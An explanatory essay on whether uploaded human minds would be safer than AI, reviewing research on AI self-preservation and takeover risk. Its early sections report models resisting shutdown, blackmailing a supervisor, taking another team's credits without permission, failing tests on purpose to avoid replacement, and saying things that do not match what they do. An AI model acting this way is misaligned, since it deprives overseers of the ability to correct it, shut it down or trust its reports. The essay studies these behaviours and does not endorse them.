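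The team scored outcomes for the spread of similar systems by multiplying how closely a new AI would resemble the model by how much the outcome would help that AI reproduce. Models moderately favoured outcomes that scored high on this measure too. Larger models also disfavoured futures in which their strong preferences had reversed, though the team did not conclude that the models would actively resist such a change.

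These look like the preferences of a decent and fairly ambitious person, which is roughly what human writing plus a developer's discouragement of violence might produce. The way GPT-4o discounted the future favours imitation in particular. When the team offered it $1,000 now or a different sum later, its answers followed a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. People tend to discount the future in the same way, and a pure planner has no obvious reason to. Still, choosing between two sentences has no consequences for the model, so these answers are weak evidence about what it would do to get power.

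### Tests of shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether AI models would act to avoid being shut down. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, announced that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told models in advance to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when they added that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

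Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The models had been told to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, but not which mattered more. The team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each of several sets of instructions, and counted only immediate compliance.

| What the model knew | Complied at once |
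|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying took priority over the maths, and meant asking for the next problem | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown came only after it had finished the maths | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. Gemini's written reasoning discussed how to finish the maths, and sometimes whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Someone afraid of dying would presumably be more reluctant to comply after learning about the wipe.

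A commenter on the post thought this missed the point, arguing that a model whose reasoning includes the fact that it can't finish its task while switched off is already reasoning as instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, the model may simply give more weight to a clear order. Another commenter replied that a model can pursue one task without having a general tendency to preserve itself. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, but it provides little evidence that the models had anything like an urge.

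Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, that most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and that a single study of one task can't support strong conclusions. Two studies from 2026 cover a wider range of tasks, which partly addresses the last objection.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on ordinary office work. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget and could take credits from another team without permission. Across seven such tasks, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these. Blocking the honest route raised the number from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Neither telling agents that success was critical nor suggesting that their existence was at stake made a difference. When the shortcut was allowed,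 agents took it less often if it was useless than if it was useful. These results fit agents reasoning about how to finish the job, since an agent with a drive to hoard would have taken the credits whether or not the job needed them.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents respond to decisions about themselves, such as when a simulated person asks them to accept deletion or hand their work to a replacement. The researchers checked what the agents did as well as what they wrote. Across fifteen models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 percent of 6,944 conversations, ranging from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition is broad enough to include agents that protested and then complied, but in 70 percent of the self-preservation cases, the outcome the person needed never happened.

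The agents most often resisted requests to give up access or computing power, at 69 percent, which looks like a drive for resources. But in a separate comparison, they resisted a cost cut in 51 percent of conversations when it would remove the agent and in 64 percent when it would remove an ordinary tool, which suggests that they weren't only protecting themselves.

Other comparisons suggest that the agent's own fate also affected its behavior. The agent blocked the outcome in 24 percent of conversations when it faced permanent deletion and in 12 percent when it faced restriction. Agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test 24 percent of the time if a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and 5 percent of the time if it would not. Yet a coding agent that had to uninstall itself resisted in only 10 percent of conversations, or 54 percent when its memory held the only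 copy of a free clinic's notes. Resisting for someone else's sake may or may not show attachment to life. A parent who refuses to die before a child grows up seems attached to life in a way that a parent who runs into a burning house does not, though both act for someone else.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca, 2026) asked 23 models to judge identical software upgrades, both as the model facing replacement and as its proposed successor. Most models judged by their assigned role rather than the upgrade's merits more than 40 percent of the time. The bias shrank when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the same self. A backup might similarly reassure a person who shares Parfit's view of personal identity.

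Longer reasoning also partly reduced this bias. But in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 expressed a stronger wish to keep operating when it reasoned for longer.

### People or HAL 9000?

In a 2025 experiment, models working for a fictional company learned that a supervisor planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026). Anthropic considered whether its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or had failed to remove behaviour that came from the original training on text. A reduced version of the later training lowered the rate only slightly in a smaller model, and Anthropic concluded that the original training was largely responsible.

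The Next Web (2026) quotes the company's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". On this account, the model was imitating HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, more than it was imitating people. Human authors gave HAL its fear of being switched off, so the motive comes indirectly from humans, but HAL is a poor guide to how most people behave.

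Training on better stories seems to reduce blackmail. In one experiment, documents about Claude's intended character and fiction about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. By the time Anthropic described this work, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the test. Other self-preserving behaviour evidently remained, though. Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation in 61 percent of conversations with the later Claude Haiku 5.5. The model mostly stalled, often by handing the decision back to the person who had delegated it, which may sometimes be reasonable.

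Later training can also add self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on sample replies about what a shutdown would destroy, such as unfinished work and working relationships. The models then produced arguments for their own continuation in new conversations. There is less evidence that training with rewards has this effect, though *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports a suggestion by Palisade's researchers that rewarding models for solving maths and coding problems contributes to it.

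### Why Byrnes trusts neither example

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that we can infer little about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from the fact that people and language models are mostly not ruthless. He sees two ways for an AI to do impressive things. It can imitate skilled humans, as he thinks language models mostly do, and then it is about as decent as the people it imitates. Or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. He expects the second kind of AI to be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. For example, if its goal were to make people happy, it might drug them. Humans also plan towards outcomes, but evolution gave them social instincts too, including the approval reward that he proposes.

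Byrnes thinks the influence of imitating humans will fade. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and then checking whether they have built new sciences, as humans did without textbooks. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks only the ideas' consequences could guide that choice reliably for so long. Selecting ideas this way would gradually dilute what the models had learned from people.

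One commenter replied that humans could pass this test without becoming ruthless, because their planning works alongside social instincts. A model that began with human writing and then learned from rewards might keep human-like goals in the same way. Byrnes doubts that language models can do such open-ended learning. Progress since he wrote in February 2026 has made that doubt harder to defend, but it hasn't shown that human-like goals would last.

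Under his argument, an upload belongs with humans, because it would plan towards outcomes and would have social instincts if the copy preserved them. So people, whom he rejects as evidence about superintelligence, are the best available evidence about an upload, at least at first. His box becomes more relevant if uploads spend centuries selecting altered copies of themselves for results.

### How human do safe motives have to be?

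Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AI with a tangle of alien drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would leave nothing that people value. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange, but he thinks an AI's motives have to be exactly right only if it is going to remake the world according to them. He would prefer AI that follows instructions safely, and he thinks the most important requirement for this is that the AI rejects certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. Similarly, honest people refuse to tell a lie today even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later.

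Such refusals could be somewhat odd and still work. Image-recognition programs make mistakes no person would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. Carlsmith admits that refusals may not cover every route to power, and that strange motives are harder to predict. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien minds that are smarter than people.

Carlsmith's argument also implies that being human-like isn't enough to rule out a takeover. The usual case for expecting AI to take over applies even to an AI with perfect long-term values, which would take over and then do good. He also notes that humans generally resist death and brainwashing, so a faithful upload would probably do worse on the *SurvAIval* tests than Gemini 4 Argon. The upload's advantage is that people have a lot of practice predicting one another.

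### Writing about fear and having it

A language model trained on thousands of accounts of drowning can describe the need for air convincingly, but it has no blood and no brainstem cells to detect carbon dioxide. An upload of a swimmer would have software versions of those cells. If carbon dioxide built up in its simulated blood, they would signal a need for air, whether or not the swimmer had ever read about drowning. Language models therefore can't show whether an upload would keep inherited urges, because that depends on how faithful the copy is.

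Models may do more than reproduce human words about emotion, though. In a 2026 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude contains representations of emotion concepts that affect its behaviour, including how often it resorts to blackmail. Anthropic's summary suggests that strengthening the representation of calm could make a model less likely to cut corners in its code. The model therefore contains something with effects a little like those of desperation. The researchers caution that these representations may work quite differently from human emotions and needn't involve any feeling.

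Instructions also affect self-preservation in these models differently from how they affect human urges. In Google DeepMind's test, clearer instructions about what to prioritize and how to comply ended Gemini's resistance. Ms. A knew that she ought to stop gambling but couldn't, and a suffocating swimmer can't be talked out of wanting air. Self-preservation in these models looks more like an instrumental goal or a borrowed habit than an urge, so the fact that some of them accept deletion calmly is very weak evidence of how an upload would react.

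Reasoning about means should carry over much better, because it requires only a goal and the ability to plan. An upload that couldn't finish its work honestly would have the same reason as the agents to take another team's credits, and would have to rely on its scruples to refuse. Loyalty among copies might also carry over. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to protect other models, perhaps because they had learned from human writing how people protect those they love. Copies of an affectionate person would already have that person's affection, without having to learn it from writing.

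Zhang and colleagues found that agents' words matched their actions in only 43 percent of the conversations in which the agents showed self-preservation. An upload that says it doesn't mind being switched off may be sincere, but testers should also check what it does when somebody schedules the shutdown.

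## Is an uploaded mind aligned, and with whom?

Suppose engineers make a good copy of the man with nine bakeries, and he survives the scan. The copy could be aligned with him and still be a threat to his brother-in-law, whom he wants to see go out of business. It could also be kind to everyone it knows and still harm humanity, for instance by helping a government it admired make itself impossible to remove.

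People who call uploads aligned usually mean aligned with the person copied, while those who disagree usually have everyone else in mind. Specifying whom an upload is supposed to be aligned with resolves some of the disagreement. Most of the rest is about how much more powerful an upload would be than those around it.

### A faster copy of oneself

Many people worry about advanced AI because they can't see how a weaker agent could rely on a much stronger one. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), an essay on an AI safety forum, offers uploading as what it calls an existence proof that this is possible. It argues that if someone's brain were scanned and the copy run faster than the original, the copy would be more capable but would still care about much the same things. The writer expects their own copy to protect the same family and friends, try to prevent the same catastrophes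 and puzzle over the same mathematics. They also expect it to feel sentimental about the original, and say they would never exploit it for labour.

The essay makes two main claims about copies. The weaker is that a typical copy would care at least a little about its original. The writer is confident of this except when a copy is run badly, for example 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane. The stronger claim is that near-perfect alignment is possible, so that a copy could act purely for the original's sake. The writer thinks this is roughly true of some people and false of others. They concede that a copy forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and steal the original's life, which it would regard as its own. Torture could turn almost any copy against its original, and value drift would probably weaken even a very loyal copy's attachment over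 time.

Calling this an "existence proof" overstates the evidence, since nobody has run such a copy and the evidence is one person's sense of how they would behave. The argument also covers a narrower gap in ability than the one people usually worry about, because a faster copy isn't any cleverer at each step of its thinking. But copying a person does have an advantage over most plans for aligning AI. The copy would already care about what the original cares about, so nobody would have to work that out and write it down.

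The difficulty is with what people want for themselves. The baker wants to own nine bakeries, and so does his copy, but only nine exist. Philosophers call such wants indexical, because their object depends on who has them, as the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is. The baker's wish for his daughter to be happy causes no such conflict, because he and the copy have the same daughter in mind. But the urges for resources and survival are almost entirely indexical. A perfectly inherited fear of death would make the copy fear its own death. So the baker and a faithful copy should be allies in whatever he wants for other people, but rivals in much of what he wants for himself. The essay acknowledges that a person's values may fail to transfer to a copy when they are highly indexical.

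Caring "at least a little" might still be enough to keep the original comfortable. Suppose the copy controls a large fortune and gives a weight of 1 to its own wealth and a smaller weight *w* to the original's. If it values each person's wealth logarithmically, its best choice is to give the original a share of *w*/(1 + *w*).

| Weight on the original's wealth | Original's share if the copy values wealth by the logarithm | Original's share if it values wealth in proportion |
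|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | Nothing |
| 0.1 | 9% | Nothing |
| 0.01 | 1% | Nothing |

One percent of an enormous fortune is plenty to live on. But a copy that values wealth in proportion to the amount would keep all of it, even if it cared about the original almost as much as about itself. The essay's weaker claim is therefore enough to protect the original only if the copy values additional wealth less as it gets richer.

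With present methods of preserving brains, the original would be dead, so only his heirs would dispute the copy's claim to the bakeries. To be aligned with him, the copy would have to carry out what he had wanted before the scan, and people could check this only against his records and his family's memories.

A commenter on the essay raised the subtler objection that most people don't have consistent wishes to begin with. If there is a correct way to turn inconsistent wishes into definite preferences, a copy might lack the ability or the inclination to find it. It would then not be aligned even with what its original would have wanted after careful thought. The essay's writer replied that many people already live without working out what they should want, and that uploads would have plenty of time to do better once the immediate danger from AI had passed. That seems a fair answer for an ordinary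 person, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to make permanent decisions for everybody else.

### Having human desires and caring about other people's

The essay's writer doesn't believe in "human values" shared by everyone, and defends only the alignment of one agent with one person. Another writer, on a related forum, thinks this leaves out most of the danger, and that it is a serious mistake to assume uploads must be aligned with human values because they have them. Stalin had human desires, this writer argues, but other people need someone who wants *their* desires satisfied. That is unusual enough among humans to have its own name, love, and people invented locks because they are not aligned with one another.

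By this writer's standard, a truly aligned agent would have no self-interest. It would want to survive only so that it could go on helping. Even devoted parents don't meet that standard. An upload would start further from it than some imaginable AI systems, because it would probably inherit both an urge to stay alive and a goal of surviving for its own sake.

The standard is far stricter than anything people ask of their neighbours. People live fairly safely among others who are partly selfish, because the police can usually deal with anyone who goes too far. The writer's main concern is that uploads could end this safety. Even someone who uploaded early and became far more intelligent than any human could be helpless against a ruthless rival who had gone ten times further. Most uploads would lose, along with everyone who has a body. The writer doubts that a virtual palace and virtual servants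 would satisfy such a rival, because dictators also want security, admiration and obedience from real people. Dictators rarely retire, partly because they have made too many enemies to do so safely.

Commenters on the 2025 essay describe people they would not want uploaded. One had met a charming, almost completely amoral chief executive, but worried just as much about sincere people. Some of this commenter's ancestors gave up the freedom to worship as they liked to build communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. A faithful copy of one of them might be more frightening than a copy of a greedy man. Greed can level off, and a greedy upload with a whole economy at its disposal might leave others a small but ample share. Someone who wants to decide how everyone else lives would not accept that kind of compromise.

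The commenter who doubted that people have consistent wishes also feared that an upload controlling the resources of entire stars or galaxies might do terrible things, or merely settle for a future much worse than the best one available. This commenter thought that uploading carefully chosen people might be acceptable but was "a lot scarier" than pausing AI and first making progress in philosophy. They worried that power might corrupt the people chosen, and that long reflection might lead minds to selfish values, so that more thinking would make an upload worse. The essay's writer replied that they were trying to prevent extinction and could accept losing 10 or 20 percent of the future's potential. They would also start with more than ten uploads and eventually perhaps upload everyone, so that the decent ones could band together against the rest, as people do now.

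How well this would work depends partly on how many people lack a conscience. Byrnes puts it at about 1 percent, while the researcher Seth Herd gives 5 to 10 percent in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025). Among ten people chosen at random, the chance of including at least one such person is about 10 percent on Byrnes's figure and 65 percent on Herd's higher one. Even on Herd's higher figure, the chance that they would be a majority is only about 1 in 7,000. Uploading more people raises the chance of including someone without a conscience but lowers the chance that such people would be a majority.

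That is a good argument for uploading many people at once, provided they stay roughly equal. A majority offers little protection if one member can secretly make a million copies of themselves or run a hundred times faster than the rest. Another commenter pointed out that governments have had to respect their citizens partly because citizens could overthrow them. Uploads on a private server could not do this, and nobody outside might know they existed. The commenter expected governments to stop defending people who could not threaten them. The essay's writer thought this prediction too specific, but agreed that a plan would be wise.

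### Four thousand years to prepare

Carl Shulman, who described the dangers of self-sacrificing groups of uploads, also helped make a case for developing uploads. His colleague Anna Salamon presented their joint work in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people can.) The proposal requires only that uploads be safer to work with than AI systems, and Salamon calls them "a relatively known quantity" by comparison. She says they would have human values, but she admitted that this has downsides while showing a picture of marching soldiers.

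Her main argument is that emulation could give the leader in an AI race more time for safety work. If several groups are racing to build powerful AI, each has a reason to skip that work. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building an atomic bomb. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead, developed emulation first, and had enough computers to run its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design careful safety measures. Computers would also seem a thousand times slower to these researchers, which would make an experimental AI easier to monitor. And because uploads would be so much like people, governments could prepare rules for them before they existed.

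A researcher running at that speed would wait nearly three subjective years for a one-day test, so the extra time would help with theory much more than with experiments. The extra time also wouldn't help if a rival built dangerous AI by some other route in year two.

The larger problem is how 4,000 years, about the time since the Bronze Age, would change the researchers. Salamon's remedy, which is also open to Shulman's self-sacrificing groups, is to keep restarting each person from a saved copy. If the project did this every ten subjective years, it would go through 400 successive copies of each researcher, and each copy would have to learn from the notes of earlier ones. The researchers would lose whatever wisdom they had gained, and Salamon notes that moral objections might prevent the whole scheme.

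She doesn't expect a world of uploads to last, because emulated researchers could build other kinds of AI faster than ordinary researchers could. She thinks the world will probably end up in one of four lasting conditions: human extinction, totalitarianism, an AI that rapidly improves itself under control, or one that does so out of control. She thinks developing emulations first would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, and presents this as a reason to investigate further.

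The idea that an emulation is a known quantity also appears in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), in a fictional scenario about an emulation named Emma. Some people in the story find emulation reassuring because humanity has a mostly non-catastrophic record of aligning human brains with human values. They are partly right, since most children grow up to be reasonably decent adults. But that record comes from brains in ordinary bodies, among people of about the same strength. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which reviews Bostrom's reasons for thinking emulations might be safer than other AI, cautions that people may not be able to predict minds that run much faster than their own.

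### The same person in a different place

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports Daniel Eth's proposal to emulate particularly moral people. It also reports an objection, which it credits to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an emulated brain may be less moral than the original because its surroundings and abilities will be so different.

This objection applies even if the copy is perfect. A judge may have stayed honest for thirty years partly because of her character and partly because she worked in an honest court, where colleagues would have noticed a bribe. The scan copies her character but not the court. Other people don't know how much of her conduct depended on the court, and she may not know either.

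Herd makes a similar point in a comment under his essay, saying that humans are not well aligned outside their particular social setting. He says some of the people who start genocides and systems of slavery are psychopaths, but many ordinary people go along because they come to believe convenient falsehoods about the victims. Others know better but fear for their families. A copy of an ordinary, decent person's brain could do the same.

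Engineers could reduce the difference by giving the upload familiar surroundings. In a simulated town running at normal speed, with old friends and a job, the judge would probably behave much as she always had. But she would have no more power than an ordinary judge. The evidence from her past life becomes less useful as her abilities grow, which is when people would most want to rely on it.

### Copying the kindness without the greed

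In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) consider machines that, unlike uploads, imitate the essential computations of human thought without copying any particular person. Reasoning about a machine as if it were human is usually a mistake, but they argue that it would be appropriate, and even crucial, with this kind of machine. Designers could use what people already know about human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's upbringing. They also suggest that such a machine may need drives for social contact to develop its intelligence, and that these drives would make it friendlier.

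Everitt and colleagues point out that such a machine could be less safe than an exact copy of a person, because it might lack some of the safeguards in a human brain. Jilk and his co-authors answer that it will probably be hard to prove anything about the behavior of any AGI. Herd, who has since become more worried, wrote in 2025 that he still endorsed much of the paper's logic but not its rather optimistic conclusions, which he had only half accepted at the time. People have goals, deceive one another and are hard to predict. Herd thinks a human-like machine would share these traits but probably lack the social instincts that restrain them, because those instincts are so hard to reproduce.

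Byrnes would like to find out how to reproduce human innate drives. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he describes a "social-instinct AGI". Researchers would first work out some of the drives in the human hypothalamus and brainstem, especially those behind social instincts, and could then build versions of the useful ones into an AI. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, make a related case for mapping the deep-brain circuits involved in reward, self-control and social life, which existing maps of small pieces of cortex leave out. An essay in The Transmitter also argues that AI researchers don't need to import whole brains.

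An upload inherits its original's compassion along with their envy and fear of death. A designed mind might have the compassion without the envy or the fear of death. It could then want to survive only when its survival was useful, as the strict standard for alignment requires. If this worked, the designed mind would be safer than almost any upload.

Designing a mind with only the good human drives might not work, because the good and bad ones may be inseparable. On Byrnes's own theory, approval reward makes people honest when nobody is looking and also makes them seek status, so removing the status-seeking might remove the honesty too. Nobody has ever met a mind with human compassion and no fear of death, whereas the faults of ordinary human minds are familiar from billions of people. A designed mind could therefore turn out better than an upload, but an upload is the safer choice if the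 decision has to be made before the relevant circuits are understood.

### Safer than a machine, and still not safe enough

Two participants in an online discussion about slowing AI development both thought a moratorium on superintelligence would be best, followed by uploads, with superintelligence produced by machine learning last. One wanted uploading research to be part of the plan, while the other thought uploads would delay a catastrophe by a few years at most.

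The pessimist worried more about accidents than cruelty. Even the nicest person might destroy everyone by mistake if they had superhuman abilities and millions of subjective years to use them. A physics experiment might go wrong. Or the upload might grow tired of talking to people who, from its perspective, spoke one word a week, and sincerely conclude that everybody would be better off merged into a single mind. Speech would seem that slow to an upload running about 1.5 million times faster than a person, and at that speed a million subjective years would pass in about eight months.

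Very small risks add up over so long a time. If an upload had a one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal mistake in each subjective year, the chance of it making at least one over a million years would be about 63 percent. If the yearly chance were one in a billion, the total would be about 0.1 percent. The other participant thought that a much more intelligent mind would be much better at noticing and preventing its own mistakes, and that uploading several people with different values would help. Whether that is enough depends on whether the upload becomes careful faster than its projects become dangerous. Human history offers mixed evidence. Aviation has become far safer as planes have become faster, but nuclear weapons have nearly been used by accident several times.

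The writer who compared alignment to love considers uploads more dangerous than AI. Engineers might eventually build an AI with no self-interest, this writer thinks, but removing self-interest from a human mind would be harder, partly because the uploads would have to agree to it. The writer concludes that well-aligned AI would have to come first, to police the uploads. That follows only if such an AI can be built. Someone who thinks, as Byrnes does, that machine-learned superintelligence will probably be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it has good reason to prefer an upload of an ordinary person with a conscience.

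### Should uploads come first?

Salamon saw a difficulty with funding emulation research to try to get uploads before other powerful AI, even if uploads would be safer. Emulation needs better computers, better brain imaging and a better understanding of how neurons compute, all of which also help people build brain-like AI that isn't a copy of anybody.

A recent essay on an AI safety forum uses this difficulty to argue against emulation research. Its writer, who says they are far from an expert in neuroscience, agrees that a true human emulation would be extremely useful, but expects researchers to have partial emulations years earlier, such as an accurate long-term model of a neuron, a working patch of cortex or a whole mouse. Someone who wanted powerful AI rather than uploads could then enlarge the emulated mouse cortex many times and train it like other AI systems. The result might learn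 as well as a brain does without having anything like a person's character. On this view, the research does harm if researchers solve between 5 and 95 percent of the problems, and does good only if they solve nearly all of them.

Machine learning makes the danger worse, because researchers will be tempted to use it wherever they can't measure what a part of the brain does. It is easier to train software to be useful than to make it reproduce the inner workings of a particular person's mind. Each gap filled this way could make the emulation more capable without making it more human. The emulation might act like the original person for thirty seconds and then gradually stop resembling them.

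This is also a problem for the plan in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which tries to do without a scanner by training a program to predict what a person will do from recordings of their brain and behaviour. Training would use progressively older recordings, so that the program couldn't read off a decision the person had already made. Yudkowsky has compared such a program to an alien actress, who has to be cleverer than the person she plays in order to predict them, and who may have aims of her own. The plan is meant to avoid this by making prediction easy enough that simulating the person is the simplest solution. It would also start with an untrained program, so that if training failed, the result probably wouldn't be much smarter than a human. But nobody has shown that a program trained this way would keep behaving like the person in situations it hadn't met.

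Byrnes agrees that a project to build complete human emulations would produce dangerous capabilities along the way. He makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, for reasons he set out in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He thinks the cortex runs a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm. A wiring map would mostly show what one animal's cortex had learned and would reveal little about how it learns, which thousands of papers already study. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain many small circuits with particular jobs, such as tracking hunger or loneliness, and a map would help a great deal in finding out what each one does. In his recent reply to the essay, Byrnes estimates that there are a few thousand of these groups of neurons and that scientists carefully characterise about ten more each year, a rate at which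 the work would take centuries.

Byrnes thinks brain mapping would teach people more about human drives than about human intelligence, and that drives are what AI designers most need to understand. The essay's writer accepted that mapping alone was somewhat safer but remained suspicious, because many researchers have promised that a little progress in AI capabilities would greatly improve safety, and the writer thinks the results have been bad. Byrnes replied that people should require a large safety benefit in return for such progress, but not an infinite one. His reply seems sound for a project that only maps brains. It is harder to apply to a company that maps brains in order to run them, and Byrnes has supported Eon's mapping while doubting that its emulations would work.

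Another participant thought the worry was irrelevant because AI companies are advancing quickly without help from brain research. If governments banned AI research, this person would want them to fund emulation instead. The essay's writer replied persuasively that this plan makes sense only if an upload could do something important that existing AI can't. The researchers would then at some point have put that ability into a computer, where others could take it, so emulation research would be a way around the ban. The story of Emma begins with such a workaround. Governments forbid any system more advanced than the leading AI of 2030, and a company turns to emulation because the rules don't cover it.

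Uploads probably won't arrive before AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an estimate of about a 50 percent chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) didn't expect emulations soon, and thought that if they ever arrived, it would probably be in the distant future, after AGI, or both. Participants in a workshop described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* rated emulation as potentially the most valuable contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible. Byrnes has suggested that having a complete human wiring map ready in advance might bring uploads close to a tie with brain-like AI, and that with luck and very good secrecy, uploads might exist for a few years before brain-like AI does. He now thinks a bare-bones map might be ready around 2040, or 2050 or later if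 money is short.

If the experts are right that advanced AI will come before uploading, the first uploads will be less capable than the AI systems around them. They could not spend 4,000 years making AI safe, and they would find it much harder to take over the world. Their own safety would depend on the goals of those systems or of the people in charge of them.

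## What could be done to keep an uploaded person trustworthy, and is it fair to them?

Suppose a project can upload one person, and its best candidate has run a children's hospital for twenty years. She has never misused any money, her staff like her, and she once turned down a much better-paid job. But throughout, she has answered to a board that could dismiss her at a month's notice. As with the honest judge, nobody knows how she would behave without that check.

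An upload could become dangerous in several ways. It would inherit the original person's urges, and even without those urges, its goals would give it reasons to gather resources. Power might corrupt it, or competition might favour whichever uploads took the most resources. Most proposals for keeping uploads trustworthy deal with only one or two of these dangers.

### Choosing whom to upload

Carefully selecting whom to upload is mainly a way to deal with inherited urges. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare the choice to "deciding what sort of god we would like to have". They want volunteers between 21 and 65 who are friendly, charitable and averse to conflict. They would exclude anyone with a significant brain injury, a conviction for a violent crime or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including narcissistic and antisocial personality disorder.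 Using a list of ten basic human values from the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi, they describe an ideal candidate who cares a lot about independence, novelty, achievement and other people's welfare, but little about tradition or power, which the list defines as status and control over people and resources.

The project would advertise worldwide, test applicants' personalities, and have the remaining candidates live with the researchers for as long as it could afford. Feygin and colleagues suggest making the tests rather long and tedious to discourage people who aren't very interested. This could easily backfire. The people in Gidseg's experiment who rarely bought power seemed the safest to trust with it, and people like them might well not finish the tests. Feygin and colleagues also offer the first upload a form of immortality, which would appeal most to people who are especially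 afraid of dying. The project could end up with someone with little interest in power but an unusually strong urge to survive.

The hospital director would probably pass every stage. But living with the researchers would reveal little about how she behaves unobserved, because she would know they were watching. Her clean record is also weak evidence, because supervision keeps most people honest, including many who would not stay honest with unchecked power. Suppose half of all candidates would stay honest with unchecked power, and that 95 percent of that half and 80 percent of the other half have kept a clean record under supervision. Her own clean record would then raise the chance that she would stay honest only from 50 to about 54 percent.

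Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them behaves badly. This partly addresses the risk of corruption by power, because the others could notice and intervene. If each of five researchers independently had a 10 percent chance of becoming dangerous, the chance that three or more would do so is about 0.9 percent. But the same software would run all five. If it had a 5 percent chance of containing a fault that made them all dangerous, such as too much dopamine gain, the chance of three or more becoming dangerous would rise to nearly 6 percent. The researchers might also share blind spots, since they would come from one small field. Finding candidates could be difficult too, because Feygin and colleagues sensibly exclude the project's own staff and their families, who might feel pressured to volunteer.

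### Changing what an upload wants

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses augmentation, which means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading group's notes on the book, gives brain emulations as an example. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), points out that repeated enhancement could exaggerate the person's original flaws. Even a kind person might change for the worse. Danaher imagines an enhanced human deciding that it is wrong to bring people into existence and that the best outcome would be for humanity to end. The director has spent twenty years watching children suffer, and her compassion could plausibly lead her to the same conclusion.

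One member of the reading group thought that an AI designed and tested for years would be a safer starting point than an emulation, because engineers could trace the AI's values and safeguards but not the emulation's. That was a reasonable hope when the group met, but engineers can't reliably trace the values of today's language models either, so the comparison no longer favours AI so clearly.

Bostrom also considers adjusting an emulation's motives directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs. This could reduce inherited urges, and chemistry can have large effects, as it did in the patients who lost their urge to gamble after stopping a dopamine agonist. *Superintelligence 22*, from the same reading group, questions whether the method could be precise enough. A superintelligent mind might pursue something that resembles human happiness but isn't what people would want on reflection, and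 it is hard to imagine a drug that would correct this. Anyone who knew how to design one would probably understand values well enough to have nearly solved the problem already.

This objection matters less for modest aims. Relieving the director's panic attacks, or her jealousy of a rival hospital, wouldn't require a theory of human happiness. But it wouldn't remove her instrumental reasons for continuing to exist. It also wouldn't help against competition, since an employer who could reduce her jealousy could also increase her ambition. Whoever controlled the settings would have great power over her, so people would also have to ask whether that person was trustworthy.

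### Limits on copying, and who gets a vote

Limits on speed and copying would keep the director's upload about as powerful as she had been, so her record would remain fairly good evidence of how she would behave. The limits would therefore protect against corruption by power and also slow competition. But one more hospital director working at normal speed would hardly justify the cost of creating her, so whoever had paid for it would want to relax the limits.

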